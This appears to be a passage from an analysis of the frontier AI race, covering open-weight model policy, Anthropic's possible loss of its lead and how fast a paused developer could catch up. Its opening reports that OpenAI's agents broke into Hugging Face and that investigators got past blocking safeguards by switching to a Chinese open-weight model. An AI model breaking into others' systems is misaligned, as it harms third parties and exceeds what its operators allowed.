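In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its engineers tried to use OpenAI's tools to study the attack, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked them. They used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Defense One's *July's breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized*. The same article quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who expects criminals to have a model without safeguards that is as capable as the one that attacked Hugging Face if present trends continue. Safeguards that can't distinguish an investigator from an intruder do some harm, though having none does too.

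That month Jensen Huang of Nvidia led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed, and Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Amodei answered in a blog post that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He described less capable open models as "a public good" and said stopping American companies from using Chinese ones would do little against hostile governments or criminals. He wanted tighter controls on what makes powerful models dangerous, including the flow of advanced chips to authoritarian governments. Mozilla reports that Washington considered a ban and decided against it.

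Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic loses customers to those models. Still, the letter gives a little evidence about what a change of leader would mean. The two companies most likely to replace Anthropic at the frontier opposed restrictions on open weights, although both keep their own best models closed.

### Can a closed developer catch up again?

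Anthropic could lose its place without any open model reaching the frontier, and that loss would be easier to reverse. Google's Gemini was near the top in February 2026 and then fell behind. Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 157 on Epoch's general index in early September, but that Gemini 4 Argon came within three points of the leaders in October. Flash is a smaller kind of model, so comparing the two scores overstates how much Google improved. Google's return shows that a rich developer can recover from falling behind, but Google kept training throughout, so it doesn't show that a developer could recover after it stopped training.

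How long a developer takes to recover from a pause depends on how much faster than its rivals it can improve afterwards. If Anthropic paused for three months and then improved 25% faster than the leader, it would need a year to catch up, or six months if it improved 50% faster. It could catch up sooner by learning from what its rivals had released in the meantime, as open developers do now. But if AI is speeding up AI research, the leader would have better models to work with, and Anthropic might struggle to improve faster than the leader at all.

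After a two-year pause, a developer with a 25% advantage would need eight years to close the gap. The premise is close to true for a pause that long, even for a closed developer, but it is plainly false for a six-week pause.
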